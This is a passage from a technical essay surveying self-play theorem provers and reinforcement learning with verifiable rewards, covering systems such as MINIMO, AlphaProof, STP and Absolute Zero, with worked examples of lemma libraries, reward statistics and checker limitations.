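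Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show that an agent can learn to prove many more theorems and still have this problem. They treat theorems as points in a network and connect two theorems if they are about equally hard for every prover of a given kind. A conjecturer moves along these edges from theorems the prover can already prove to new ones nearby. Chen and Li assume that the network is well connected, meaning that for any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed share of the edges lead out of the set. They also assume that a prover trained on a batch of theorems can prove most others like them. Under these assumptions, they show that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

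But all of those theorems could be increasingly complicated sums. Chen and Li therefore suggest also counting the theorems within a few edges of something the prover can already prove. In their illustration, two provers can each prove six theorems, but the second has many more new theorems within reach because its six are spread over two clusters instead of one. They give a method for choosing conjectures that increases this spread but don't test it on a working prover. The problem also arises with pretrained language models, since a similar system built on them needed hand-written filters to remove inelegant conjectures.

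### What proofs cost without lemmas

MINIMO is also limited because it proves every theorem from the same fixed axioms and stores what it learns in the network's weights rather than in a library that later proofs can cite. This takes a great deal of computation as proofs get deeper.

Suppose a system has no rule for induction. It is given that some property P holds for 0, and that for every number x, P(x) implies P(x + 1). To prove P(1,024) directly, it has to apply the second fact 1,024 times. With lemmas, it can first use that fact twice to show that P(x) implies P(x + 2) for every x, then use this lemma twice to show that P(x) implies P(x + 4), and so on. The tenth lemma is that P(x) implies P(x + 1,024), and setting x to 0 finishes the proof. Proving the ten lemmas takes only 20 uses of earlier results. With 30 lemmas and 60 uses, the system can prove P(1,073,741,824), which would take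 more than a billion steps without lemmas.

A proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them, and in richer logics the gap can be far larger. The search space grows even more than the proof length, because the number of possible proofs increases exponentially with their length. An agent with a fixed library of lemmas soon reaches theorems whose shortest proofs it has no realistic chance of finding, however well it has learned to choose each step.

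Poesia and Goodman (2022) ran into this barrier with school algebra in Peano, the formal language that MINIMO later used. At any point in a proof, Peano allows only a finite number of next steps. The researchers used it to write exercises from five sections of Khan Academy's beginning algebra course. An agent trained by an existing reinforcement learning method learned to solve the first two sections, where solutions take up to six steps. It made almost no progress on the other three, apart from trivial equations such as x + 0 = k. Poesia and Goodman estimate that an agent choosing steps at random would find the shortest solution to x + 1 = 2 with a probability of about 10⁻¹². At a million attempts a second, finding it would take about 12 days on average.

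Students solve such equations by subtracting 1 from both sides and simplifying, without citing the associative law. This shortens a nine-step formal solution to three steps. Poesia and Goodman therefore gave their agent a way to find patterns in its own solutions and turn each pattern into a single new action. With these shortcuts, it learned to solve all five sections.

The agent received the exercises in random order. When the researchers sorted them by which shortcuts depended on which others, the order agreed significantly with Khan Academy's. A second agent that practised in the recovered order learned much faster than the first. The teaching order, like AlphaZero's chess openings, therefore follows partly from the structure of the subject and not only from human choices. But the agent had the second degree of contact, since teachers had written the exercises to build on one another.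 A random collection of true equations might not have contained such an order.

MINIMO had no exercises from a teacher, so it would also have to decide which of its own theorems were worth keeping. Kasriel, Lu and colleagues added this step to MINIMO's loop in *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (2025). Their method, UseFor, counts a theorem as useful if later proofs reuse it and having it available makes other proofs more likely to succeed. They trained models from scratch in the same three subjects and report that the models produced many useful theorems. They measured usefulness partly by how often proofs used the theorems and partly by asking a language model to judge them. Using a language model as a judge brings human contact into the evaluation, and Ota and colleagues point out that a theorem that looks useful to a judge may still not help with any proof.

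### A library grown from three axiom schemes

Ota and colleagues built their own agent, which has only the first degree of contact and grows a library of this kind. They tested whether its theorems help a different system. The agent builds its proofs on a stack and at first chooses moves at random. Whenever only one formula is left on the stack, the agent has proved that formula, even if it was aiming for a different one. It adds the formula to its list of goals and trains its network to repeat the moves that produced it, so one failed attempt may supply several new goals and their proofs. In later attempts, the agent draws a goal from the list.

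After 25 rounds of this, the agent selects theorems for its library, favouring general ones that it has trouble proving again. For instance, it drops (A → B) → (A → B) if it has A → A, because putting A → B in place of A gives the longer formula. If the agent has aimed for one of the remaining theorems n times and succeeded m times, it estimates its chance of success as

(m + 1) / (n + 2),

and it prefers theorems with low values. The added numbers stop it from reading too much into a few failures. A theorem that the agent tried once and failed to prove scores 1/3, while one that it proved in two attempts out of ten scores 1/4, so the second goes into the library first.

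Each theorem in the library becomes a new move that puts the whole theorem on the stack at once. The researchers then start again with an untrained network, which has the library but none of the old network's acquired skill. Over six generations, they added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 theorems, for a total of 38.

The library matters because each attempt has at most seven moves. With only the axiom schemes and modus ponens, just 471 sequences of moves could leave a single formula on the stack, so the agent would soon run out of new theorems. Adding the first 20 theorems raises the number of sequences to about 1.4 million, and the full library raises it to about 14 million. The library also lets a short proof stand for a much longer one. A seven-move proof can use four formulas, each of which may stand for a proof from the previous generation, so by the sixth generation seven moves could represent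 as many as 8,191 moves from the axioms.

The agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 of 30 test problems that Poesia and colleagues had collected from Kleene's textbook. Ota and colleagues also gave the 30 problems to GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, and allowed it one attempt at each. At its highest reasoning setting, it solved seven. The comparison is unfair, as Ota and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent had made more than a million attempts in all. Models have also improved a lot since GPT-5. Still, the result shows that proofs in this system are hard to find even for a model trained on many logic textbooks.

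Next, the researchers put the agent's library in GPT-5's prompt, and its success rate rose. One problem that it solved only with the library was A → (¬A → B), which says that anything follows from a contradiction. Its proof used two of the agent's theorems. The first is ¬A → (A → B), which is nearly the same statement with the two assumptions swapped. The second is much less natural:

(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))).

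This is the second axiom scheme with an irrelevant assumption D inserted in the middle. It's hard to imagine a textbook giving it a name, but it is what allows the swap:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ¬A → (A → B) | First library theorem |
| 2 | (¬A → (A → B)) → (A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B))) | Second library theorem, with A for D |
| 3 | A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)) | Modus ponens on lines 1 and 2 |
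| 4 | (A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B))) → ((A → (¬A → A)) → (A → (¬A → B))) | Scheme 2 |
| 5 | (A → (¬A → A)) → (A → (¬A → B)) | Modus ponens on lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A → (¬A → A) | Scheme 1 |
| 7 | A → (¬A → B) | Modus ponens on lines 5 and 6 |

Each of the two library theorems has a seven-move proof from the axiom schemes, so the agent could have found both in its first generation. If we replace the theorems with those proofs, the seven lines in the table become 19 moves, far beyond the agent's limit.

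This is good evidence that a system with only axioms can find internally useful theorems, and that those theorems are useful to other systems too. But GPT-5 had only one attempt at each problem, so luck may explain some of the problems it solved only with the library. Propositional logic is also very easy to check by computer. A formula with three letters can be tested almost instantly by trying all eight combinations of true and false. The agent therefore found convenient ways to prove, within a deliberately inconvenient system, truths that were already easy to establish. Ota and colleagues note that they tested only one axiom system, and that nobody knows yet whether the method would scale to richer ones such as set theory.

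### Ten lemmas without any training

The newest result suggests that a system may not need to learn anything to build a useful library of this kind. *Direct cognition problem* (Gromov and Evdokimov, November 2026) describes a program that also starts from three axiom schemes of propositional logic. It has no target theorem and doesn't use a language model. It derives consequences of the axioms, records which intermediate results many proofs share, and keeps ten of those results, each with a full proof. The ten proofs take 27 steps in total.

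The researchers tested the ten lemmas on a catalogue of 30 proofs that the program had never seen. The catalogue lists combinators, which are simple functions that rearrange or copy their inputs. As in Lean, each function is also a proof. For example, the finch takes three inputs and applies the third to the second and then the first. As a proof, it shows that if A and B hold, and B implies that A implies C, then C holds. This proof takes 16 steps from the axioms alone. Three of the ten lemmas, including A → A, supply parts of it and shorten it to nine steps.

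The lemmas shortened all 30 proofs and saved 90 of 412 steps. Proving the lemmas themselves took 27 steps, so the net saving was 63 steps, or about 15%. One of the ten lemmas turned up in all five runs of the program. In a test the researchers devised afterwards, this lemma alone shortened 26 of the 30 proofs, and 331 of 475 proofs of familiar theorems in a second collection.

That last result bears on the earlier question of whether a closed system would end up with the same mathematics as people or with a different "small ribbon". At least one lemma seems useful almost regardless of who is looking for it. But it comes from a subject with very few basic ideas, so different systems have little room to diverge.

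### Inventing the steps of an induction proof

A system can go wrong in more ways in arithmetic, partly because many proofs depend on induction. To prove that a property holds for every whole number from 0 upwards, you show that it holds for 0, and that if it holds for x, it also holds for x + 1. Choosing the property is the hard part, because the statement you want to prove often isn't in a form that makes the second step work.

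Gauthier and Urban (2025), in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, trained a system to invent such properties. Its 16,197 problems were based on sequences in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Each problem gives two programs that seem to produce the same sequence, and the task is to prove that they always do. For the triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10, ...), one program adds the numbers from 1 to x, and the other computes (x² + x)/2.

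Let v(x) be the result of the first program. The system found the property x² + x = 2v(x). It holds for 0, since both sides are 0. Going from x to x + 1 adds 2x + 2 to the left side. It also adds x + 1 to v, and so 2x + 2 to the right side. The two sides therefore stay equal, and both programs always give the same answer.

The system started by combining symbols more or less blindly to form properties. It kept those that were true for small numbers and passed them to Z3, an automated prover, which had a fifth of a second for each proof. This solved 2,506 problems. Gauthier and Urban then trained a small neural network on the successes to turn a problem into a useful property, much as a translation program turns a sentence into another language. The network generated new properties for every problem, Z3 tried them, and the shortest successful ones became training data for the next round. After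 hundreds of rounds over three months, on one computer with four old graphics cards, the system had solved 5,565 problems.

One of its inventions led to a sudden jump in the number of solutions. One solution used it in the 42nd round of the first run, and 31 did nine rounds later. The invention is a pattern that relates the difference between successive terms of one sequence to the terms of another, much the same idea Gowers had started from when he was about 11. For example, in the sequence 1, 15, 85, 435, each term is five times the previous one plus 10. The differences are 14, 70 and 350, which are twice the terms of the simpler sequence 7, 35, 175. This pattern makes it easy to prove that the two sequences are linked, and it works for many other pairs because it contains no particular numbers.

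Three standard provers, including Z3, solved 2,265 of the problems between them with a minute for each. That comparison makes the self-taught system look better than it should, because those provers are weak at induction. When Gauthier and Urban gave the provers a few simple human-designed properties, such as "the two programs agree on several terms in a row", the provers solved 5,079. The self-taught system did slightly better, and 1,272 of its solutions were to problems the provers hadn't solved with those properties. So it found some ideas that its creators hadn't thought to include, along with many that a person could have supplied much sooner with one good suggestion.

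"From scratch" also means only that the network started with no examples of useful properties. People had collected the sequences, and an earlier self-learning program by the same group had written the programs that compute them, so this is the second degree of contact.

### Geometry from random diagrams

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which is a little older, got furthest with theorems it had generated itself. *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (2024) describes how Trinh and colleagues trained its language model. Few people have written geometry proofs in a form that a computer can check, so the team had a program draw about a billion random diagrams and work out everything that followed from each one by fixed rules of deduction. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs.

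The most valuable of these theorems have proofs that need points the theorems don't mention. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and you want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A standard proof adds the midpoint D of BC and so splits the triangle into two with sides of the same lengths. AlphaGeometry's generator found such added points by tracing conclusions back through random diagrams, and about 9 million of its examples contained them. A language model with no earlier training learned from these examples to suggest what to add to a diagram when the rules of deduction couldn't finish a proof.

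AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best earlier program had solved 10. Its deduction rules alone solved 14, so a good part of its strength came from rules people had written. Random diagrams were enough for the rest, which is remarkable because nobody had selected them for being interesting. Trinh and colleagues found some well-known theorems among the theorems derived from the diagrams. The program had no way to distinguish these from the other 100 million, but this wasn't necessary because people supplied the olympiad problems.

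### How far each system got

The table also includes what people had to choose, since none of these systems was free of human decisions.

| Work | Subject | Furthest result | What people still chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poesia and colleagues | Propositional logic, arithmetic, group theory | Improved on textbook logic and basic arithmetic without training on either | The axioms, the formal language and the aim of hard but provable conjectures |
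| Kasriel and colleagues | The same three subjects | A library of theorems that later proofs reuse | The same, plus two tests of usefulness and a language model as judge |
| Ota and colleagues | Propositional logic | 9 of 30 textbook problems and 38 lemmas that helped GPT-5 | The axioms, the seven-move limit, the size of the library and the two rules for selecting theorems |
| Gromov and Evdokimov | Propositional logic | 10 lemmas that shortened 30 unseen proofs | The axioms, limits on size and the rule for selecting lemmas |
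| Poesia and Goodman | School algebra | All five sections of a course | The axioms and the exercises |
| Gauthier and Urban | Integer sequences | 5,565 of 16,197 problems | The sequences, the symbols available, the prover and the preference for short solutions |
| Trinh and colleagues | Plane geometry | 25 of 30 olympiad problems | The deduction rules, the ways of drawing diagrams and the olympiad problems |

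The systems at the bottom of the table received more from people and also ran at a larger scale, and either difference could explain why they solved harder problems. AlphaGeometry trained on 100 million theorems, while MINIMO trained on about a thousand conjectures and whatever it recovered from failed searches. Nobody has run an agent like MINIMO or Ota and colleagues' with anything close to the computing power that AlphaZero used, so we don't know whether their small results are due to the approach or only to limited computing power.

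More computing power would probably produce more theorems and better lemmas, but it's less clear that it would produce new concepts. Every system in the table worked with a vocabulary that people had fixed in advance. Ota and colleagues' agent can combine → and ¬ in endless ways, and MINIMO can state conjectures about groups because someone had defined a group. Neither can define a new concept from a recurring pattern and then state conjectures about it, which is how mathematicians got from counting to prime numbers. The properties that Gauthier and Urban's system invented come closest, but each exists only to complete a particular kind of proof. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces an environment called Fermat, in which a program can create new concepts and prove theorems about them. The program can create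 far more concepts than it could ever explore, so it needs a way to score how interesting each one is.

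## What automatic checking can teach, and what it cannot

Most of the systems in the previous section learned from a checker's verdicts, but at a very small scale. AI companies and university groups use the same kind of reward to train much larger models, nearly all of which had already learned from human text. Their results give some idea of what a checker can add to what a model learns from that text.

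### How verdicts change a model

In training with a verifiable reward, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and those that pass the checker become more probable. A common version gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, then subtracts the average reward for that problem to get a score. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. The program adjusts the network in proportion to these scores. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score is 0 and the network doesn't change.

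If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 64, this is about 0.94, so the model would learn nothing from about 94% of problems this hard. The average squared score is roughly p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and gives an idea of how much the model can learn from a problem.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance that all 64 attempts get the same verdict | p(1 − p) |
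| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 94% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 53% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | Almost zero | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 53% | 0.01 |

Some methods rescale the scores, which flattens the peak at 0.5, but rescaling doesn't help when all the verdicts agree. More attempts make a success more likely, but the number needed rises as p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, falls. If p is one in a thousand, the model needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and if p is one in a million, it needs about 693,000.

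In experiments, training also works best on problems of medium difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares training sets of different difficulty, using the same total number of attempts for each. Medium-difficulty problems gave the best average results on five mathematics benchmarks in all three model settings. A checker is therefore most useful when the system already has a fair chance of solving the problem, and someone or something has to keep supplying harder problems as the system improves.

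### AlphaProof's supply of problems

People supplied the problems for AlphaProof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company built the prover by combining a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Because people have written relatively little mathematics in Lean, the team trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements.

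AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and training reinforced the proofs that Lean accepted. Trying both matters because a translated statement may be false, in which case the system can learn from disproving it. A mistranslated statement differs from the original problem, but it is still precise enough for the prover to practise on.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) explains this kind of search and builds a much smaller open version of it. The network reads what remains to be proved and suggests tactics. Lean runs each tactic immediately, rejects the invalid ones and returns any new goals. Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. Induction, for example, leaves one goal for the number 0 and another for the step from x to x + 1. When several tactics could work on the same goal, only one has to succeed. The search keeps track of both kinds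 of branching, so it can work on each goal separately.

In this search, the reward for a complete proof is minus its depth, the number of steps along its longest branch. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into two parts that take three and five more steps. The proof has nine steps but a depth of six, so its reward is −6. The network also learns to predict this reward for unfinished proofs, which helps guide the search.

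In Kripner and Straka's system, a component called the matchmaker selects the theorems that the prover practises on. Once the prover has attempted a theorem a few times, the matchmaker picks it less often if the prover has never proved it or has proved it several times in a row. This keeps most of the practice in the middle rows of the table above.

AlphaProof keeps learning while it works on the hardest problems. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it generates millions of variants of a problem and trains on them. If the model would solve the original only once in ten million tries, attempting it directly will almost certainly teach the model nothing. But it might solve a special case or a simplified version once in ten tries, and what it learns from that may make the original easier.

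Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the six problems into formal language. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of the gold-medal threshold. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Gowers, who helped score the solutions, said one of the constructions was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art."

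AlphaProof learned a lot from the checker, since nobody gave it proofs of its practice problems. But people had chosen the original problems, and AlphaProof had already learned from text. Kripner and Straka's version, NanoProof, also trains first on mathematical text, then on Lean code, then on human proofs from mathlib. They say it needs this preparation because writing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself. NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power and proved about half the problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of olympiad and undergraduate problems. Provers built on large language models now prove nearly all of them.

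### A prover that writes its own exercises

A fixed collection of problems eventually stops being useful, because the prover has learned what it can from the easy ones and the rest are too hard. At one point in training, the prover in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) attempted 2.5 million proofs of about 79,000 statements it hadn't yet proved. Only 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000.

Their system, the Self-play Theorem Prover, adds a conjecturer that writes statements closer to the prover's level. One pretrained language model serves as both conjecturer and prover. To prepare it for conjecturing, Dong and Ma trained it to produce a theorem from a proof library when given an earlier theorem from the same file and a lemma that both proofs use.

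In each round, the conjecturer writes new statements related to ones the prover has already proved. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each unproved statement from the human collection. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover proved in at least one but no more than a quarter of its attempts, if the proof uses the given lemma. The prover trains on correct proofs of statements it can prove less than half the time.

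Dong and Ma also had to stop the conjecturer from making statements hard by making them complicated, as MINIMO's conjecturer had done. They divided the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of its statement, and discarded the fifth of the conjectures with the lowest ratios. This removes long statements with short proofs, but it may miss a family like e·(e·(e·a)) = a, where the proof lengthens along with the statement. They also gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the unproved human statements, so that the conjecturer would keep covering different subjects.

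With Lean, the system wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs over 48 rounds. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary language. The best earlier result was 13.2%, from a system that trained on its own correct proofs but didn't write conjectures. When the experiment used another proof checker, Isabelle, the prover proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures, so it had far more successes to learn from. Including the conjectures in a final round of training also improved results on two other collections by about two or three percentage points.

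The conjectures stayed close to their starting points. From 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, the system produced (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. From an infinite sum involving √5, it produced the same sum with a variable in place of √5. These are sensible exercises, and the second is a generalisation a student might make. They suggest that self-play can produce variations on known problems, but they don't show that it can start a new area of mathematics.

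STP didn't completely solve the diversity problem, either. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting statements are varied, and that training can become unstable as the mix of problems changes. STP also remains closely tied to people, because it takes its starting statements from a human collection and pulls its conjectures back towards that collection in every round.

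### What "zero data" means

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human-written problems from this stage of training. Their model writes small computer programs in the language Python and questions about them, then tries to answer the questions. Running the programs gives the correct answers.

There are three kinds of question. Take a program that squares a number and adds 1:

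- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input 3, and has to predict the output, 10.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 10, and has to find an input that produces it. Both 3 and −3 are correct.
- In induction, it sees examples such as 1 → 2 and 2 → 5, along with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen.

The model is rewarded as a solver for each correct answer and as a proposer for each good question. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that solve the question, except that it is 0 when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a question solved once earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5. The proposer therefore does best with questions the solver rarely gets right, even though the solver gets the strongest signal from questions it solves half of the time.

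Zhao and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights. Although the models practised only on programs, the general model's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.5% to 38.4%, and that of a version specialised in programming rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Averaged over programming and mathematics, the specialised version scored 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best similar model trained on human-written problems. In mathematics alone, the best model trained on human-written problems scored higher, at 45.8%.

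"Zero data" describes only the reinforcement learning, in which the models received no human-written questions or answers. The researchers supplied just one example, a program that returns its input. But the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, and the researchers designed the three kinds of question and wrote the instructions for them. After that, the setup is almost a closed system, because Python returns the results of calculations but no facts about the world.

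The gains depended heavily on the starting model. When Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1, a model of similar size from Meta, its mathematics average rose only from 3.4% to 6.8%. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion weights, rose from 20.2% to 43.0%. The procedure was the same in each case, so most of the variation must come from the models' earlier training or their size. Absolute Zero is good evidence that a pretrained model can do without human exercises for a while, but it is almost no evidence about a model that starts with random weights.

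### When self-play could continue indefinitely

Both systems depend on a supply of problems slightly beyond the solver's reach. Chen and Li use the network of theorems mentioned earlier to give conditions under which this supply would never run out. They count a prover as knowing a theorem if it writes a correct proof with at least some fixed probability p. A prover's chances of proving two neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2. A prover that knows one theorem can therefore prove each of its neighbours with probability at least p/2, which is high enough for repeated attempts to find a proof. Retraining on those proofs then raises the success rate to p for all but a small share ε of the new theorems.

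The process also needs enough new neighbours to move to. In its simplest form, Chen and Li's condition is that, for any finite set of theorems A, the sum of its members' connection counts is at most κ times the number of connections leading out of A. The constant κ is the same for every A.

A long chain of theorems fails this test. A stretch of 100 theorems has 200 connections by this count, but only two lead out, and the ratio of total to outgoing connections grows without limit as the stretch gets longer. A prover on such a chain gains at most two theorems a round. A tree in which every theorem has three neighbours passes. A connected set of m theorems in the tree has 3m connections by the same count, and m + 2 of them lead out, so κ = 3 is large enough.

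Under these assumptions, Chen and Li prove a lower bound on the number of known theorems that grows each round by a factor of

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))².

For the tree, with ε = 0.01, this is about 1.10, so the bound grows by about 10% a round. If ε is above 1/18 (about 5.6%), the theorem no longer guarantees growth. Small training errors matter because each round builds on the one before.

To keep this growth from consisting mostly of artificial statements, Chen and Li designed a conjecturer that favours neighbours leading to different parts of the network. Suppose theorems come in clusters of 1,000 similar ones, and each theorem is connected to the other 999 in its cluster and to one theorem in each of four other clusters. A conjecturer that picks a neighbour at random leaves the cluster with probability 4/1,003, or about 0.4%. Chen and Li's conjecturer also checks where a further random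 step from each neighbour would lead. The 999 neighbours inside the cluster lead to much the same places, so together they count as roughly one option, while the four outside count as one each. This raises the probability of leaving to about 4/5, or 80%.

For real theorems, Chen and Li propose training a network to place theorems close together if random steps from the same starting point often reach both. STP could use this to keep its conjectures varied, instead of relying on human statements. But the theory assumes that a program can list a theorem's neighbours, and nobody has shown that real mathematics is connected in the required way. A conjecturer could also move quickly among many clusters that are all worthless.

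### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Training with an automatic checker may only help a model use what it already learned from people, in which case the human record limits what the training can achieve. If the training can also add new abilities, a model could eventually go beyond that record. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether it adds new abilities, mostly through experiments that give models many attempts at the same problems.

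*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

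A made-up example with two problems shows how training can have both effects. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and the other in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

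To check whether the original models had just guessed the right answers, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school-level questions. The original model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The original models also already assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. By contrast, models that learned from a stronger model's written solutions gained new ways of reasoning.

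Another result from 2025 made the checker's role look even smaller. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues gave a Qwen mathematics model random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out habits the model already had. The effect mostly did not appear in other model families. This is a good reason to distrust conclusions drawn from Qwen alone, including some in this section, but it doesn't show that correct rewards are useless.

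Other researchers replied that the training in such studies had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with.

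*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the decline that Yue and colleagues found. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, so its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which reduces its chances on other problems. In one of the paper's runs, three-quarters of the training raised the average success rate on a single attempt only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

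The average can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, as Chen and colleagues found. They followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, although a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. They then trained a model only on problems that its current version had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

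A model can learn what to avoid before it has ever succeeded if failures receive a negative reward, because training then makes the failed attempts less probable and everything else more probable. In the earlier calculation, a problem taught the model nothing if every attempt failed, because that calculation assumed a method that scores attempts against their average.

I don't think these gains are conclusive, because a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its success rate is one in a thousand, it will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. The model may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems from the start, but only rarely.

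Looking inside the models hasn't settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable role early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed what a model writes but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of what a model does, and a feature with no measurable role early in training could still have been present then.

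Part of the disagreement is about words. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so any training can be described as making existing possibilities more probable. This is true even of AlphaZero, whose untrained network could in principle have played a perfect game by luck. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even sampling symbols at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. The practical question is how improbable a solution can be before training has no realistic chance of reaching it.

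*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can reach such solutions by mastering their parts. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 12% of the time. The model then regularly finds a proof that was practically out of reach, though this could still be called sharpening because it could already do every step.

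*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reviews theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the starting model already gives enough probability to the right kinds of answer. According to the paper, it remains unclear how far models can learn completely new skills this way. For current systems, I think human text probably supplies most of the reasoning steps, and the checker helps the model combine them in ways that people may never have tried. But most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and much larger models with longer training could behave differently.

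### What a pass doesn't show

Even a well-trained prover can be rewarded for the wrong thing, sometimes because of faulty software. Kripner and Straka found that a program they used to send proofs to Lean accepted some invalid ones, so they checked every proof again as ordinary Lean code. A system trained on wrongly accepted proofs could learn to produce more of them. This kind of error can be fixed, but even when the checker works perfectly, a formal statement can still differ from what someone meant by it.

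Suppose the exercise is to prove that a² + b² ≥ ½ for positive numbers a and b with a + b = 1. A translator might mistakenly declare a and b to be whole numbers. No two positive whole numbers add up to 1, so the assumptions contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from them. The prover can finish with a one- or two-line proof that would work equally well for 0 = 1, and Lean will correctly accept it.

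Dong and Ma examined a random sample of 20 LeanWorkbook statements that their system hadn't proved. Sixteen were accurate translations, but only seven of the 20 were provable. Some of the original problems had left out an assumption. They estimate that the highest possible score on the whole collection is between 38.7% and 68.5%, so STP's 28.5% is between about two-fifths and three-quarters of the most any prover could achieve.

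This audit doesn't measure how often a prover gets credit for proving a statement that nobody intended. Dong and Ma sampled only unproved statements, and a mistranslation that makes a problem easier, like the one with whole numbers, would probably end up among the proved ones. To find such mistranslations, someone would have to compare the proved statements with the original problems.

How much this matters depends on what the proofs are for. In training, a mistranslated statement is still a usable exercise, which is why AlphaProof could use millions of machine translations. At the olympiad, the solutions had to answer the original questions, so Google DeepMind had people translate the problems. A closed system wouldn't have this difficulty with its own conjectures, because they aren't translations of anything. But the difficulty would return as soon as someone wanted to use one of its theorems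 to answer a question from outside the system.

A pass also doesn't show that a statement was worth proving. One of STP's conjectures is that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. This is true, but the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma remark that the conjecture may help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory, but is unlikely to appear in any collection of problems. Lean would accept a proof of either statement, but people would want to remember only the stronger one, that the remainder is 0.

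## Judging whether a theorem is useful from inside a formal system

A closed system gets no outside feedback on which theorems are worth keeping, so it needs a score that a program can compute from the theorems, their proofs and the connections between them. Researchers have proposed such scores since the 1970s, and a study from November 2026 compares several of them with mathematicians' choices.

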